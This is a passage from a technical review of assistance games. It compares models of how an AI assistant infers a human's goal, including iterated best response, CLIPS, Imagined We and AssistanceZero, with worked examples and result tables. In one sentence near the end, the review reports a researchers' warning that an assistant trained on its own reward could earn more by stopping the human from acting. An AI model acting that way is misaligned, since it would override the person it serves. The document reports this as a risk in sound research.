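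The noise in R1's replies is essential. If R1 always gave its best reply, H2 would be indifferent between the two placements under both goals, which is the tie that stalled iterated best response at 1.6. A noisy R1 breaks the tie. Take βᴿ = 1 and the prior of 0.2. After "side", R1 believes in A with probability 1/3, so it values the reply "side" at 2/3 and "top" at 4/3. It chooses "side" 34 per cent of the time. After "top", the reply "side" is better by 2, and R1 chooses it 88 per cent of the time. H2's two options then have these values:

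| Goal | Human starts with side | Human starts with top |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants A now does better with "side", because there is a 34 per cent chance that R1 will finish the shape by mistake. A human who wants B does better with "top", because R1's reply to it is more dependable. Previously, only a human who wanted A had a reason to prefer one placement.

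With βᴴ = 5, H2 starts with "side" 99 per cent of the time if the goal is A and 10 per cent of the time if it is B. When R3 sees "side", its belief in A becomes

0.2 × 0.99 / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 0.71,

and it places its own block at the side. R1's belief could not exceed 0.33. The result depends on how reliable R3 takes the human to be:

| Human rationality, βᴴ | R3's belief in A after "side" | R3's reply |
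|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | top |
| 2 | 0.42 | top |
| 3 | 0.53 | side |
| 5 | 0.71 | side |
| 10 | 0.95 | side |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the belief goes to 1 as βᴴ goes to infinity, for any action that is best for H2 under exactly one goal. They say such an action has pedagogic leverage.

### How reliable the human has to be

H2's preference between the two placements comes entirely from R1's mistakes, so it shrinks as R1 becomes more reliable. For priors below 1/3, the difference in value falls in proportion to exp(−κβᴿ), where

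κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b).

For "side" to remain a clear signal, βᴴ must grow faster than exp(κβᴿ). At the prior of 0.2, κ is 2/3, so each unit increase in βᴿ roughly doubles the human rationality required. R3's belief in A exceeds one half when βᴴ is above 2.7 at βᴿ = 1, above 20 at βᴿ = 5 and above about 545 at βᴿ = 10.

Too much noise is also a problem, because as βᴿ goes to zero, R1 replies almost at random whatever the human does. A human who wants A still prefers "side", because it earns reward directly, but a human who wants B has almost no reason to avoid it, so "side" is weak evidence for A. As βᴿ shrinks, βᴴ has to grow faster than 1/βᴿ. At βᴿ = 0.1, βᴴ must be above about 17. If the prior is 1/3 or more, making R1 more reliable no longer requires human rationality to grow exponentially, because "side" can already give R1 good enough evidence that the human wants A.

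Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that people can correct R3 from any starting belief. That holds for a perfectly rational human, but at low priors anyone else would have to be highly rational. At a prior of 0.01 with βᴿ = 1, a human with βᴴ = 5 who wants B starts with "side" 48 per cent of the time. Seeing "side" therefore leaves R3's belief in A at about 0.02, no higher than R1's ceiling. The belief would pass one half only if βᴴ were above roughly 270.

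Their algorithm avoids these numbers by computing the limit of perfect rationality directly. Because it assumes the person is perfectly rational, it treats "side" as proof of goal A at any prior, even at 0.01, where the odds are 99 to 1 against A.

### Games that one round can solve

R3 is in general only an approximation, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define a class of games in which it is exactly right. They call a game action-separable at a given state and prior if no two goals share a best action for H2 and if, after any of these best actions, the team can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

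In an action-separable game, the limiting policies of H2 and R3 form an optimal equilibrium. Any action H2 takes reveals the goal to R3 and loses no reward, so after R3's reply the team earns as much as a fully informed team would. No pair of policies can earn more, and with a shared reward the best pair is always an equilibrium. The building game is action-separable once two blocks are left, since "side" for goal A and "top" for goal B both let the team earn the maximum of 2.

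The algorithm checks the conditions and finds the policies together:

1. Compute H0's policy, R1's belief after each human action and R1's noisy replies.
2. For each goal, find the human actions with the highest value against those replies.
3. Stop without a solution if two goals share such an action, or if the action loses any reward.
4. Otherwise, record which goal each action signals. The assistant looks up the goal and gives the best reply for it.

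The running time is O(|Θ| |Aᴴ| |Aᴿ|), proportional to the number of combinations of a goal, a human action and a reply. With ten goals, ten human actions and four replies, there are 400 combinations, whereas the coordinator described earlier would have 10¹⁰ · 4, or 40 billion, actions to consider at a single step. The algorithm also needs the value of the later states for each goal as an input, and the count of 400 doesn't include the work of computing these values. In a long task, that work requires planning too, although without hidden information.

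This speed does not contradict the hardness proof for single exchanges. An action-separable game needs a different human action for each goal, so it must have at least as many human actions as goals. The coverage games in the proof are hard because they have fewer signals than goals, so they are not action-separable.

It also excludes many other cases. For example, if two goals share a best action, the assistant can narrow down the possibilities but can't settle on one goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this "split leverage" and leave it to future work. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) raises a related objection to planning methods in which the human always takes the single most probable action for each goal, because those actions may not distinguish all the goals.

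The class also excludes games in which the human gives up reward to signal. In the office-supplies game, a human with θ near 0.5 gives up a little reward to inform the assistant. θ can also take infinitely many values, while the human has only three ways to make two items. The game therefore fails both conditions, yet one round of best responses reaches its optimal equilibrium. The conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary, so a negative result from the algorithm doesn't show that R3 would do badly.

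The only demonstration so far is a simulation of the building game, with two goals and two placements per player. Even there, the theorem doesn't apply from the first move, because the first block is equally consistent with both shapes wherever it is placed and so can't signal the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also leave out placements that would suit neither goal, on the grounds that a robot that saw one would normally lose confidence and decline to act.

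### What the better belief is used for

In the building game, R3 answers "side" with "side" because it now believes the goal is A, and it answers "top" with "side" because that is right for both goals. R3 therefore places its block at the side whatever the human does, as would a robot that had a fixed instruction to do so and no model of the human.

The rise in the score from 1.6 to 2 therefore comes at least as much from coordination as from inference. R3's inference about the goal justifies its reply, but R3 would give the same reply if the human had done the opposite. The team scores higher because the human can count on that reply and choose the first block to fit it. This works only if the human expects the reply, and a human who ignored the assistant would score worse with R3 than with R1.

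Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to human cues, and so gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of people is inaccurate. The building game supports the claim about control. Greater responsiveness is a less convincing explanation for it, because the human's move strongly affects R3's belief but has no effect on its action. R1 reacts to each move by doing the opposite, which cancels the human's choice.

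The grass example depends more on the inference itself, because a robot that later chooses its own route should cross the grass in one case and avoid it in the other.

### An equilibrium close to the literal meaning

Jacob and colleagues reject the idea that pragmatic behaviour is a recursion that stops early. In *Regularized Conventions*, it is an equilibrium of the game with their penalty for departing from normal usage. The speaker maximises

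u_S(π_S, π_L) − λ_S · KL(π_S ‖ τ_S),

and the listener has an objective of the same form. Here u_S is the expected reward for being understood, minus the cost of the words. The default policy τ_S describes how people generally use them. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. The number λ_S sets the weight of the penalty.

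The player's choice probabilities come from multiplying each option's default probability by exp(value/λ) and rescaling. For example, suppose a player has two options, a usual one with default probability 0.9 and an unusual one with default probability 0.1 that earns 1 more. The player chooses the unusual option 23 per cent of the time when λ = 1 and 94 per cent when λ = 0.2.

If the default is to choose at random, this rule is the Boltzmann policy with β = 1/λ. The noisy R1 can therefore also be seen as a player with a penalty that pulls its replies towards random choice.

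They differ in where the calculation ends. Jacob and colleagues object that the predictions of recursive models can depend heavily on the number of levels, which the modeller has to pick. The building game supports their objection. With βᴴ = 5, continuing the chain with the same noise raises the assistant's belief in A from 0.71 at R3 to 0.99 at R5, but the assistant replies "side" in both cases. With βᴴ = 2, the belief is 0.42 at R3, just under 0.50 at R5 and 0.56 at R7, so an assistant that stops at R3 or R5 would place its block on top, while one that stops at R7 would place it at the side.

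An algorithm called piKL-Hedge computes the equilibrium. Both players begin with every option equally likely. In each later round, a player responds to the average of the partner's past policies, and the penalty pulls that response towards the default. In RSA, a player responds only to the partner's latest policy. The players' average behaviour converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the game with penalties. This is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium and requires only that neither player could have done better by committing to one fixed policy throughout. The distance from the default policy shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

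One test uses a case that standard RSA cannot explain. "I got the car to start" suggests that something was unusual, while "I started the car" doesn't, although either sentence could describe a normal or an unusual start. In the test, the normal start has probability 2/3 and the unusual one 1/3, and the utterance cost is 0.2 for the long sentence and 0.1 for the short one. The short sentence saves an RSA speaker the same effort whichever event they mean, so they use it equally often for both, and the pragmatic listener learns nothing about the event from the choice of sentence.

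Penalties break the symmetry. The normal event is more frequent, so it has more weight in the expected reward, but not in the penalty. The speaker therefore departs further from the default when describing the normal event, and uses the short sentence more often for it. In the resulting equilibrium, the short sentence means the normal event and the long one means the unusual event, as in English.

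Jacob and colleagues also compared the models with human data. The first column of the table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements about what a word refers to in four simple reference games. The second gives the percentage of cases in which the model identified which of three colours a human speaker was describing.

| Model | Correlation with judgements | Colours identified |
|---|---|---|
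| Literal listener | 0.74 | 83.3% |
| Exact best response to a literal partner | 0.90 | 74.3% |
| RSA | 0.95 | 83.4% |
| Regularized Conventions | 0.96 | 83.6% |

The gap between RSA and the regularised equilibrium is too small to decide between them, especially because the correlations use the best settings found for each model. On the colour task, even the literal listener does nearly as well as the rest. The clearest difference on that task is that exact best response does poorly, which suggests that some softening of the players' choices matters more than whether the model stops after a few levels or continues to an equilibrium.

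Both approaches need something like H0, one as a starting point and the other as an anchor. Égré and Spector argue that theories of language need such a layer. If a word's meaning were only the pattern of its use, a speaker who called squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half would make both words vague. Yet both words have exact definitions, and a square satisfies each of them.

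The anchor can be pragmatic instead of literal. Jacob and colleagues describe the default as what people expect from ordinary speakers, who are already pragmatic. They point to earlier work on the board game Diplomacy, where researchers used the same algorithm with default policies learned by imitating human players.

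## Modelling the human as planning for both partners

The literal and pragmatic models treat the human and the assistant as two separate planners, each of whom either ignores or predicts the other. Two people moving a table through a doorway usually work out how "we" can get it through instead, and each takes an end. A designer can assume that the user of an assistant plans the same way.

### Joint intentionality

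Carpenter (2009) describes shared intentionality as the skills and motivation to share goals, intentions and other psychological states with other people. Joint intentionality is the form that involves two partners. *The SocialAI School* (2023) summarises the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello's theory, in which joint intentionality emerges at around nine months of age. From then on, a child understands that the partners in a shared activity form a "we" with a single goal, and that each partner has a separate role within it.

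Tomasello and Carpenter's *Shared intentionality* (2007) compares chimpanzees with one- and two-year-old children. Chimpanzees follow another animal's gaze and act in groups, whereas the children attend to things jointly with a partner and collaborate. Older partners can also agree explicitly to act together. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*, one person proposes an activity and the other agrees, after which either may rebuke the other for not doing their part.

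The theory suggests how someone building an assistant can avoid the endless series of beliefs about beliefs. If both partners would work out the same plan for the group, each can compute it and carry out their own part without predicting what the other expects. But they may arrive at different plans if several are equally good or if one partner doesn't know the goal.

### Settling on one target

Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, describe a model called the Imagined We. It starts from an ideal team in which one central mind directs all the partners. Since no such mind exists, each partner imagines it, plans from its point of view and does their own part of the plan.

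*Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (Tang, Stacy and colleagues, 2020) showed that simulated hunters who reason like this can converge on a joint target from a random start. Each hunter treats the whole team's movements as evidence about which prey "we" are chasing. For example, suppose three hunters face two equally likely prey, and each hunter is twice as likely to step towards a prey if that prey is the team's target. If two hunters step towards the left prey and one towards the right, the odds are 2 × 2 to 2, or two to one, in favour of the left. The hunter who stepped right reaches the same odds and turns round.

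*Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025) compared Imagined We hunters with people and with agents that had learned to hunt for a shared reward. People and Imagined We hunters both committed to a single prey and performed well regardless of how many prey there were or how fast they moved, but the shared-reward agents did not. In one demonstration accompanying the paper, three shared-reward agents each chased a different prey and caught nothing. Teams that mixed people and Imagined We hunters hunted about as well as all-human teams.

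So a shared reward is not always enough to coordinate a team, at least with the learning method in that study. The results are weaker evidence about how people think, since different kinds of reasoning can produce the same chase. *Cooperation cognition and the elusive role of joint agency* notes that many non-human animals also hunt cooperatively.

Hunting is also easier than assistance in that any prey will do as long as everyone chases it, whereas an assistant can be wrong about what its user wants.

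### Requests between partners who share the work

Stacy and colleagues applied the Imagined We to a task of this second kind. Two partners stand on a grid with several items, and only one of them, the speaker, knows which item is the target. Reaching the target adds 8 to the team's reward, and each step subtracts 1. The speaker can walk to an item, give up, or name one colour or shape without reducing the reward. The listener then has a turn.

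Suppose the best available word fits two items. The target is seven steps from the speaker and three from the listener, and the other item is two steps from the speaker and six from the listener. If the listener considers only the word's meaning, the listener picks an item at random. Asking then earns ½ × (8 − 3) − ½ × 6 = −0.5 on average, so the speaker does better to walk to the target and earn 1. If the listener also considers how far each partner would have to walk, asking earns 5, because the listener can rule out the item that the speaker would have fetched herself.

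Small children seem to make this inference. Stacy and colleagues cite an experiment by Grosse, Moll and Tomasello (2010) in which an adult made an ambiguous request for one of two identical objects, one near the adult and one further away. Toddlers fetched the far one more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were full.

In the model, the speaker chooses a signal with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where the utility comes from the actions the signal is likely to lead to. To predict those actions, the speaker works out how the signal will change the shared belief about "our" goal. The Imagined We therefore still includes a model of the listener's inference, though in its simplest form the listener only checks which goals the signal truthfully fits.

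Stacy and colleagues ran simulations with two to nine items and analysed the cases in which asking was the best choice. With nine items, the Imagined We earned 71.5 per cent of what a perfectly informed team could earn. A version of Rational Speech Acts that considered walking costs when deciding whether to speak earned 3.7 per cent, and a model that divided up the work without pragmatic reasoning earned 19.4 per cent.

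In another simulation, the shallowest Imagined We pair earned 78 or 64 per cent of the maximum, depending on the position of a barrier. The deepest Rational Speech Acts pair earned 50 or 45 per cent. Deeper recursion still helped the Imagined We, by an average of 19 or 25 per cent. In both models the worst pair was a speaker who reasoned deeply and a listener who didn't. The simulation had no human participants, and knowing who should fetch what is especially useful in its task. Stacy and colleagues leave it to behavioural experiments to test whether everyday conversation needs as little recursion.

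### Who does what in the kitchen

Partners who know the goal still have to divide up the work. In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed a method for doing this, Bayesian delegation, and tested it in kitchens based on the video game *Overcooked*. Every agent knows the recipe but must guess who will do which sub-task. With two agents and two sub-tasks there are four allocations, two in which the agents take different sub-tasks and two in which they work on the same one.

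An agent's prior favours allocations that the team can complete quickly. It then updates its belief from what everyone does:

P(allocation | history) ∝ P(allocation) × Πₜ Πᵢ exp(β Qᵢ(sₜ, aᵢₜ))

Qᵢ is the value of agent i's action for the sub-task that the allocation gives it. At each step, the agent acts on the most likely allocation. If both agents have the same sub-task, the agent plans as if it controlled both of them, then carries out its own half of the plan. If they have separate sub-tasks, the agent predicts how its partner would move if everyone else stood still, and plans a best response. So Bayesian delegation still uses a short chain of levels of reasoning, but only to stop agents getting in each other's way.

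Over nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, two agents using the method needed 35.3 steps on average. They needed 37.6 without belief updating and 50.4 with a uniform prior. Agents that couldn't plan a shared sub-task needed over 71 and failed in kitchens where a counter separated the two cooks, who had to pass ingredients across it. For two agents, a sensible prior and the ability to plan together mattered much more than updating. Updating mattered more with three agents, where it cut the average from 41.3 steps to 34.5.

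Wang and colleagues also showed 45 people six scenes from the kitchens and asked what each cook was doing. Bayesian delegation matched their judgements better than the four alternative models did. When paired with partners of other types, the Bayesian delegation agents took 48.3 steps, slightly fewer than the 48.8 taken by agents with a uniform prior.

### One plan and one inference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search) for assistance games in which the human can speak. They model the human as computing one plan for both partners and expecting the assistant to do its share. This human plans as if the assistant also knew the goal, so the plan contains no model of what the assistant believes. The assistant works out the plan for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which plan the human is following.

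Planning for both partners takes less computation because it leaves beliefs out of the human's plan. In the earlier example with 100 world states and 10 goals, an H2 who tracks the assistant's belief to the nearest tenth has about 92 million combinations to consider, while a joint planner has 1,000. If each partner has four actions, choosing for both raises the number of options at each step from four to 16. CLIPS avoids this increase by assuming that the partners take turns.

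The literal assistant R1 also makes only one inference from one plan. It differs from CLIPS in what it assumes the human expects. Suppose a person is equally likely to want an item behind a locked door or an item beside that door. The key lies in the opposite direction, next to the assistant. To get the item behind the door, a person who ignores the assistant would go for the key, while one who plans for both partners would go to the door and expect the assistant to bring the key.

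If H0 wants the item behind the door, each step towards the door makes its route two steps longer than a step towards the key would. So if the person walks towards the door, R1's belief in that goal falls, at β = 1, from 0.5 to 0.12 after one step and to about 0.0025 after three. An assistant that expects joint planning stays at 0.5, since people with either goal would walk to the door. It has learned nothing about the goal yet, but it hasn't ruled out that the person wants the item behind the door and is waiting for help.

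### From a plan to an instruction and back

CLIPS handles an action or an instruction in five steps.

1. For each goal, it computes a joint Boltzmann policy, π(aᴴ, aᴿ | s) ∝ exp(−β Q(s, aᴴ, aᴿ)). Here Q is the expected cost of reaching the goal, so cheaper pairs of actions are more likely. A fast search updates the costs near the current state as play goes on. The assistant doesn't know β and considers 33 values from 1/8 to 32.
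2. It simulates the policy some steps ahead and keeps the salient actions, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door. The human's command is a random subset of these, with at most three or four actions depending on the task.
3. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express each command in the words that the assistant heard. The probability of an utterance u under a plan is the sum over commands c, P(u | π) = Σ P(u | c) P(c | π).
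4. The assistant multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability of the utterance and of the human's action under that goal's plan, then rescales the results to sum to 1.
5. It uses the QMDP shortcut to choose the action with the lowest expected cost under the new belief.

The language model only scores wordings. It doesn't infer the goal or choose what to do.

An assistant can infer a person's goal from a command. Suppose the person is equally likely to want a yellow gem, which requires the assistant to hand over a red key, or a green gem, which requires a red key and a blue key. A person who wants the yellow gem can only ask for the red key, while one who wants the green gem can ask for either key or both. If those three commands are equally likely, a person who wants the green gem asks for just the red key one time in three. A request for just the red key therefore raises the assistant's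 probability that the person wants the yellow gem from 1/2 to 3/4. The assistant makes the pragmatic inference that someone who needed the blue key might have mentioned it, even though the modelled human didn't consider how the assistant would interpret the request.

The human in this model doesn't try to choose the most informative command. A person who wanted the green gem and anticipated the inference would always mention the blue key.

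### Why the assistant's own actions are not evidence

A joint policy gives probabilities for the assistant's actions as well as the human's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that using both in the fourth step can mislead the assistant. If it hasn't moved so far, it may infer from its own inaction that the human's goal requires no help.

For example, suppose two goals are equally likely. In the joint plan for the first, the assistant moves with probability 0.9 at each step, and in the plan for the second, it waits with probability 0.9. The assistant is undecided and waits for three steps, during which the human does nothing informative. If it counts its own waiting as evidence, the odds for the second goal become 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1. This gives it strong reason to keep waiting, even though it has learned nothing about what the human wants.

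The correct update uses only the probability of the human's actions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues express this with Judea Pearl's do-operator, which marks an action as an outside intervention, so it is not evidence about its causes in the model. The assistant follows its own policy, not the human's plan, so its behaviour isn't evidence of that plan. The update still takes the consequences of the assistant's actions into account, because they change the situation in which the human acts next.

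The hunters in Imagined We and the cooks in Bayesian delegation do count their own actions as evidence. This suits their tasks, because a cook who starts on the tomatoes changes what the others expect, and it doesn't matter which cook ends up with the tomatoes. In an assistance game, an assistant that followed the same rule could become convinced by its own actions that the human has a goal they don't have.

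### What the tests of CLIPS compared

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 55 problems for two simulated worlds. In the 30 problems of Doors, Keys & Gems, a human on a grid wants one of four gems, and the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. The other 25 take place in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with 6 to 12 possible goals per scenario. In one, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for the forks and knives, and the assistant has to work out that the human needs three of each.

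One hundred people in the United States each judged 15 of the grid problems, so every problem had 50 ratings. They saw the human player's moves and instruction, then chose the likely gems and the keys or doors the assistant should deal with. The table shows the results for the grid. Precision is the share of the chosen keys and doors that were right, and the last two columns give correlations with the raters' average answers.

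| Method | Probability of true goal | Precision of help | Plan length relative to CLIPS | Correlation, goals | Correlation, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CLIPS, instructions only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal instructions, most efficient reading | – | 0.65 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
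| Literal instructions, random reading | – | 0.58 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

CLIPS was more accurate than the average rater, and it agreed with the raters' average answers more closely than a typical rater did (the median correlations for individual raters were 0.85 and 0.87). In VirtualHome it gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 with instructions only and 0.25 with actions only. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could interpret images, often misread the map, so its scores are weak evidence about later models.

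One of the problems shows why an assistant should plan with its whole belief about the human's goal. The human asks for a red door to be opened, and there are two. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the most likely gem, but opening it would put another likely gem out of reach, while Door 3 leads to both. CLIPS opened Door 3. A variant that sampled one goal from the same belief and planned only for that goal opened Door 2 in 66 per cent of cases.

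The actions-only version did poorly partly because of how it was tested. In the main experiment, the assistant stopped updating its belief once it had heard the instruction. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it keep watching, the precision of the actions-only version rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15 per cent longer than those of CLIPS in the main experiment. When both versions kept updating, the actions-only plans in VirtualHome were shorter on average than those of CLIPS (1.03 against 1.12), though the CLIPS figure includes one problem in which the two partners got stuck. An instruction is most valuable early on, before the human has done much.

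The raters also only watched. The assistant's partner was a simulated human who followed a joint plan for the true goal unless the assistant clearly wasn't cooperating, so the study measured efficiency with a partner that largely fit the assistant's model. The study supports the claim that CLIPS interprets people's behaviour much as observers do, but it doesn't test whether people plan jointly when working with an assistant.

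### Is there really less recursion?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that their approach needs "less recursion than iterated best-response" and avoids the intractability of equilibrium solutions. The method's structure supports this, because the modelled human plans without reasoning about the assistant's beliefs. The experiments don't show how this simplification affects performance, since the baselines include neither iterated best response nor an equilibrium solver. No baseline isolates the effect of joint planning either. The instructions-only and actions-only versions use the same joint plans as CLIPS but each lacks one source of evidence, and the literal baselines follow instructions without inferring a goal. GPT-4V guesses the goal from the instruction and a picture of the scene, without an explicit planner, so it differs from CLIPS in much more than joint planning.

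In the building game, a joint planner who wants goal A plans to put both blocks at the side. One who wants goal B can plan "side, then top" or "top, then side". Both plans earn 2, so this person starts at the side half the time, exactly like H0. After seeing a block at the side, the assistant's belief in A is therefore at most 1/3, and at β = 1 it is 0.31. The assistant puts its own block on top, and the team earns 1.6. A human who anticipated a fallible R1 would have avoided the side when aiming for B, but a joint planner doesn't, because they assume the assistant will do the right thing.

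Now suppose the human can place their own block and then say where the assistant's block should go. If the first block is at the side, a person who wants A says "side" and one who wants B says "top". If the first block is on top, the person wants B and says "side". The assistant can therefore identify the goal every time, and the team earns 2.0.

An assistant that simply obeyed instructions would also earn 2.0. The gain in this game comes from being able to communicate in words, and inferring joint plans helps only when an instruction is ambiguous or incomplete.

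The person also has to speak often for the team to do well. If they give the instruction with probability p, the team earns 1.6 + 0.4p on average, because the instruction only helps when the person wants A. In CLIPS the chance of speaking doesn't depend on the goal, so the assistant learns nothing from silence. A person who understood the assistant could speak only when they wanted A, and an assistant that understood this could take silence after a block at the side to mean B. They would earn 2.0 with far fewer words, but both would have to reason about each other, which CLIPS leaves out.

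The office-supplies game gives a similar result. The human's two items add the same amount to the reward whatever the assistant makes, so a joint planner makes the same items as H0, and the pair earns 69 on average instead of the optimal 69.27. If the human can say what the assistant should make, the average rises to 69.28, slightly more than the best silent pair earns, because the human doesn't have to make a less valuable item as a signal.

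### Several good plans, and partners who leave them

Planning for the group doesn't settle which of two equally good plans the group will follow. Suppose both players in the building game know that the goal is B but have to place their blocks at the same time. If each picks one of the two plans at random, they pick different plans half the time and earn nothing, so they average 1 instead of 2. Taking turns solves this, because the assistant can see which plan the human has started.

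Instructions can bring it back. In CLIPS, the command comes from a simulated run of the policy, and the model draws the human's next action separately. If the simulated run breaks ties at random, the model allows a person who wants B to announce one plan and then start the other. Suppose the human says "put yours at the side" before placing a block there. A real person with goal B would have no reason to do both, so this should prove that the goal is A. In the model, however, each has probability ½ under B, and the belief in A is only

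0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ¼) = 0.5.

The assistant would then be indifferent between obeying and doing the opposite. If the command and the action came from the same run, the belief would be 1.

People may also want to divide the work in a way that doesn't minimise the total cost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed for this on the grid by considering four sets of costs, some of which give the human's actions twice the cost of the assistant's. In VirtualHome, they changed the model of instructions so that the human could leave all the remaining items to the assistant, even if sharing the work would be faster.

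The assistant may depart from the plan too, because it doesn't know the goal. In the experiments, the simulated human started planning alone once the assistant's behaviour was ten times more likely to be random than cooperative. The CLIPS assistant doesn't model this change and assumes that the human makes a new joint plan from every state. If a user gives up on the assistant and goes to fetch a key alone, the assistant may conclude that they want something for which fetching the key themselves is the best joint plan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in Bayesian delegation, where a cook who has passed the lettuce across the counter doesn't recognise that their part is finished and that they can move on.

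### Many goals and no questions

CLIPS needs a plan for every hypothesis about what the human wants. This is manageable on the grid, where four gems and four sets of costs make 16 hypotheses, but not in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues, which has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. The number of commands also grows with the number of salient actions. Ten actions give 175 subsets of at most three, and 20 give 1,350, before CLIPS removes the unlikely ones. The language model has to score the person's words against each remaining command.

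Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sequential Monte Carlo methods, which keep a limited set of weighted hypotheses and replace unlikely ones as evidence arrives. Their current program ignores hypotheses with a probability below 0.02 when it chooses how to help. This saves time with 16 hypotheses, but with 51 or more equally likely ones, the program would ignore them all.

The assistant also can't ask what the human meant. Adding a question to its list of actions would not be enough, because QMDP assumes that the goal will become clear after the next step whatever the assistant does. Suppose that in the building game the human has silently placed a block at the side. The assistant can now wait, with a penalty of 0.1, ask about the goal, with a penalty of 0.2, or place its block on top, for an average reward of 1.33. Under QMDP, asking has a value of 1.8 and waiting has a value of 1.9, so the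 assistant waits. The human has no more blocks to place and says nothing, so the assistant's belief stays the same and it waits again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning over the assistant's possible future beliefs instead. Such a planner would ask, because waiting reveals nothing about the goal.

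## Learning the human model from data

All the models so far derive the human's behaviour from an assumption about how people reason. A designer can instead record people doing the task and fit a model to what they did. In the building game, the assistant needs to know how often people with goal B start at the side. Suppose that 15 of 100 recorded players with goal B did so, and that everyone with goal A did. Seeing "side" then raises the belief in A from 0.2 to

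0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.15) ≈ 0.63,

so the assistant should answer "side". The designer doesn't need to know whether these players were ignoring the assistant, teaching it or planning for both partners.

Fixing the human's policy turns the game into a POMDP, regardless of where the policy came from, so the designer can use the computation on the assistant. But estimating the policy by counting what people did for each goal works only if there are few goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried learning the policy from recordings in a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, where the model has to predict what people would do with goals that nobody in the recordings had.

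### Building a house in Minecraft

Their game is a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person and an assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the person sees the plan. At each step, a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any one time. The reward is the reduction in the number of blocks left to place or break to finish the house, so a correct action has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one has a reward of −1.

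Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. They then developed their own algorithm, AssistanceZero. The table compares the two with the same simulated human, on houses not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
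|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO has to learn to predict the house and to act on the prediction at the same time. Placing a block increases the reward on average only if the block is more than 50% likely to be correct. Early in training most blocks are wrong, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO avoided this partly by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may get more reward by stopping the human from acting.

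### Search with a predicted goal

AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires the outcome and reward of each move, but in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that predicts, from the history of play, the best action for the assistant, the future reward, the human's next action, and the type of block in each cell of the finished house.

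Each simulated future then takes four steps:

1. Choose an action for the assistant, favouring actions that have done well in earlier simulations and those that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw the human's action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a situation that is new to the search. Use the predicted future reward for everything after that point, and update the values of the actions that led there.

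The search runs 100 simulations per move in training and 20 in tests. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to match the moves the search chose, the rewards that followed, the human's actual actions and the actual house. A further loss term keeps the network from overfitting its house predictions to the latest houses. Without this term, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25 to 18 per cent in a smaller test. Without a memory of earlier moves, the share fell to about zero.

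The network predicts the house directly instead of using Bayes' rule, which would require calculating how likely the human's action is under each possible goal. It learns to do this from simulated games in which the true goal is known. With ten block types (including air) and 1,100 cells, it needs 11,000 probabilities instead of 10⁴⁰⁰. Because the reward is a sum over blocks, these are enough to estimate the reward for a placement. But they can't represent correlations between cells. If the roof is either all wood or all stone, the network can give each roof cell even odds, but it can't express that the cells will match. It has to learn to update the probabilities for all of them once the human places the first roof block.

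Once trained, the network did just as well without the search, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

### Which model of the player

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes. In half of the episodes the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player who couldn't see the plan acted as the assistant. They compared eight models of the human. Two were trained by reinforcement learning alone, without the recordings, and three imitated the recorded players. The other three use a method called piKL, which searches for actions that earn reward but stay close to an imitation model. This is much the same compromise as the penalty in *Regularized Conventions*.

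The table shows each model's cross entropy, which is lower when the model gave more probability to what people did, and how much of a house each model built alone.

| Human model | Cross entropy, people alone | Cross entropy, people with assistant | House built in 10 min | House built in 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
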